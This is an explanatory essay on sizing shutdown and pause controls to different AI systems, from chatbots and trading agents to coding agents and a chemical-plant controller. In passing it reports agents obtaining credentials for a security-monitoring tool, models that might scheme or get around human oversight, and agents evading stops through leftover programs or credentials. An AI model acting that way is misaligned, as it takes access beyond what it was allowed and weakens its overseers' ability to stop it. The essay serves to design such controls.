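How much control a chatbot needs depends on what people use it for. A shop's chatbot that gives the wrong opening hours is easy to correct. A companion chatbot may be talking to someone who is suicidal, and it can do serious harm within one conversation, so it needs an automatic pause. Perez describes a Californian bill that did not become law. It would have required the operator to stop the chatbot from replying to a user who twice expressed a credible crisis within 72 hours, until a human moderator had reviewed the situation. Silence could also hurt someone in crisis, so the pause should connect the user to a person.

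For a trading agent, the pause has to handle half-finished trades. The agent might buy $10 million of shares and plan to sell a matching contract to protect against a fall in price. If the pause comes between the two trades, the firm owns the shares without the protection, and a 3% fall costs it $300,000. A simple program outside the agent should therefore cancel unfilled orders and then complete the protection or alert a trader. The same program can enforce a limit on total losses, which the agent shouldn't be able to change.

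The phone's built-in model needs only a low level of control, even though it runs on a huge number of devices. A remote setting will reach some of them late or never, but that is tolerable while the model only summarises messages. If the vendor lets it make payments, the phone needs a way to pause the model even when the vendor's servers are down.

A driverless car is hard to equip with a stop that doesn't need AI. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) explains that inherently safe designs often limit what an autonomous system can do, so designers add safety functions that judge the situation and may themselves use AI. Finding a safe place to park takes that kind of judgement. A car could have a separate backup for this and, as a last resort, a very simple system that turns on the hazard lights and brakes gently in its lane.

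### The case for outside control of frontier models

Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 shows that a company-wide shutdown can work for a *frontier* model (one of the most capable in existence) when the developer cooperates. Outside control is for a developer that refuses to cooperate or has lost control of its own systems. Such a loss of control is plausible, since OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the company's security-monitoring tool in July 2026.

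But suitable chips are years away, and Perez found that no law in force covers the chips, servers or electricity that a model depends on. For now, outside control would mean that a cloud company or data centre operator could disconnect the model under a lawful order, without the developer's help. Because an attacker could abuse this power, governments should reserve it for models that could contribute to a catastrophe.

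Developers can raise the control level before they release a model. In August 2026, OpenAI couldn't rule out that Astra, a model it was still developing, had reached the company's critical threshold for hacking ability. OpenAI continued development, but Perez recounts that it paused internal activities with Astra that didn't meet stronger security requirements and moved the model into isolated test environments with restricted tools.

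A developer that grades its own model has a reason to choose a cheaper level, so someone else should check its assessment. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes such a check. A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough, and this one argued that Google DeepMind's model couldn't scheme against its developers. The reviewers found no analysis of how serious a failure would be, so they used the car industry's factors. They rated severity as high, thought exposure could also be high if Google used the AI in Search, Android and Chrome, and were unsure about controllability because the AI might get around human oversight. They recommend that reviewers always make their own assessment and compare it with the developer's.

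### Two systems in detail

The next table answers the six questions for a software company's coding agent and for an AI system that controls a chemical reactor.

| Question | Coding agent | Plant controller |
|---|---|---|
| How bad can the harm be? | A deleted database or a security hole | An explosion or toxic leak |
| How fast does it come? | Seconds for a deletion, perhaps months for a hidden flaw | Minutes |
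| Can anyone undo it? | Code changes yes, leaked passwords no | No |
| How many people does it reach? | Everyone who uses the company's software | Staff and neighbours |
| Is stopping dangerous? | Sometimes, such as halfway through a database update | Yes, if steps happen in the wrong order |
| Could it evade a stop? | Yes, through other programs or stored credentials | Only if it can reach the shutdown equipment |

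The coding agent's main problem is speed. In the hypothetical company that Carlucci and colleagues studied, a person reviews suspicious activity about 30 minutes after the agent finishes. If staff need another ten minutes to decide and stop it, the stop time is 40 minutes. An agent that runs ten commands a minute will run 400 more in that time.

If the company could tolerate only 20 bad commands, the formula would limit the agent to one command every two minutes, and programmers would soon stop using it. The company should instead control commands according to how hard they are to undo. Editing a separate copy of the code is easy to undo, so the agent can do that at full speed. Perhaps 2% of its commands, such as publishing an update or deleting data, are hard to undo. That is eight in 40 minutes, or 96 in an eight-hour day.

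A person who spent two minutes approving each of the 96 commands would need more than three hours a day for one agent. The company could instead hold each command for 40 minutes, which gives the reviewer time to cancel it. This would delay the agent's work, but nobody would have to approve the harmless commands. The company can't wait for a reviewer to act on some commands, such as those that read passwords and send them to an outside address. It needs an automatic pause that takes effect before those commands run.

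Carlucci and colleagues' list of ways a stop can fail is useful for testing the pause. The list includes stops that leave programs or credentials behind, and stops that interrupt an operation after it has deleted the old data but before it has written the new. The company should test for all three failures on a busy agent. If the agent works inside an AI developer's own training or monitoring systems, the control level should be higher, because the agent may be able to change the tools that would stop it.

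The plant controller clearly needs a local stop. Its designers have to determine how reliable that stop must be:

highest acceptable chance of failure = tolerable accidents per year / dangerous situations per year

Say the plant's old controller let the pressure rise dangerously once in 20 years, and the company will accept an explosion no more than once in 10,000 years. The shutdown system can then fail at most once in every 500 times it is needed, which is SIL 2. If the new AI controller lets the pressure rise dangerously once in five years, the shutdown system can fail only once in every 2,000 times, which is SIL 3. The plant needs a better off switch because its new controller is less reliable, even though the worst possible accident is the same.

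Testing affects the result too. If a shutdown valve can jam without anyone noticing until the next test, then

chance of failure when needed ≈ jams per year × years between tests / 2

A valve that jams once in 50 years and is tested yearly has a 1 in 100 chance of failing when needed. To reach 1 in 2,000, staff would have to test it about every 18 days. They could instead install two valves in a row, either of which can stop the flow. With yearly tests, the chance that both are jammed is about 1 in 7,500 if they fail independently. Dirt in the pipe or the same careless repair could jam both, so the second valve should ideally be a different type.

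The AI controller shouldn't be able to reach either valve. Perez would also require a clearly marked manual switch on any equipment an agent controls. In a chemical plant, that switch should start the planned shutdown sequence.

### When a text model gets tools

A system can need a higher level of control even if its model stays the same. For example, a housing company might start with a tool that drafts messages. Staff check every message, so account suspension is enough. If the company then lets the tool email 5,000 tenants directly, a false eviction notice could reach all of them before anyone notices, so the tool needs an automatic pause. If messages wait an hour before they go out and staff can cancel them, a company-wide shutdown might be enough.

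Next, the company lets the assistant book repairs and pay contractors. The assistant now holds credentials for other companies' systems, so it needs an automatic pause that also revokes those credentials. Finally, the company connects the assistant to its buildings' boilers. A wrong temperature could scald someone or leave an elderly tenant without heat in winter, so each boiler needs a local stop that keeps the temperature within safe limits.

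One way to keep track is to grade an agent's autonomy. A guide from Berkeley uses six levels, L0 to L5, and recommends giving each agent only the permissions it needs. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026) objects that this suits unchanging systems, but agents choose tools, request permissions and delegate tasks in ways nobody specified beforehand. For example, the housing assistant might ask a maintenance agent to change a boiler it can't reach itself.

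The objection is a good reason to base the control level on everything an agent can reach, including through other agents. The company can also limit that reach from outside, with caps on how often the agent acts, how much it spends and how many systems it can affect. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) allows systems at its highest level of autonomy to take high-stakes actions only within a defined area and only if the actions can be reversed.

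Replacing the model can also raise the level. Carlucci and colleagues warn that a new model may behave differently overnight, while monitors are still set up for the old one. Slower changes also matter, such as exceptions to the permission rules that build up over months. The housing company should therefore ask the six questions again and repeat the drills whenever the assistant gets a new tool, permission or model.

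Someone also needs the authority to take tools away. Carlucci and colleagues examined what AI companies publish about their own use of agents. They found a named role that could expand a model's use before a full audit, but none that could restrict it. At the housing company, whoever approved the boiler connection should also be able to remove it. Removing it would take the assistant back down a level and cost much less than fitting a new stop to every boiler.
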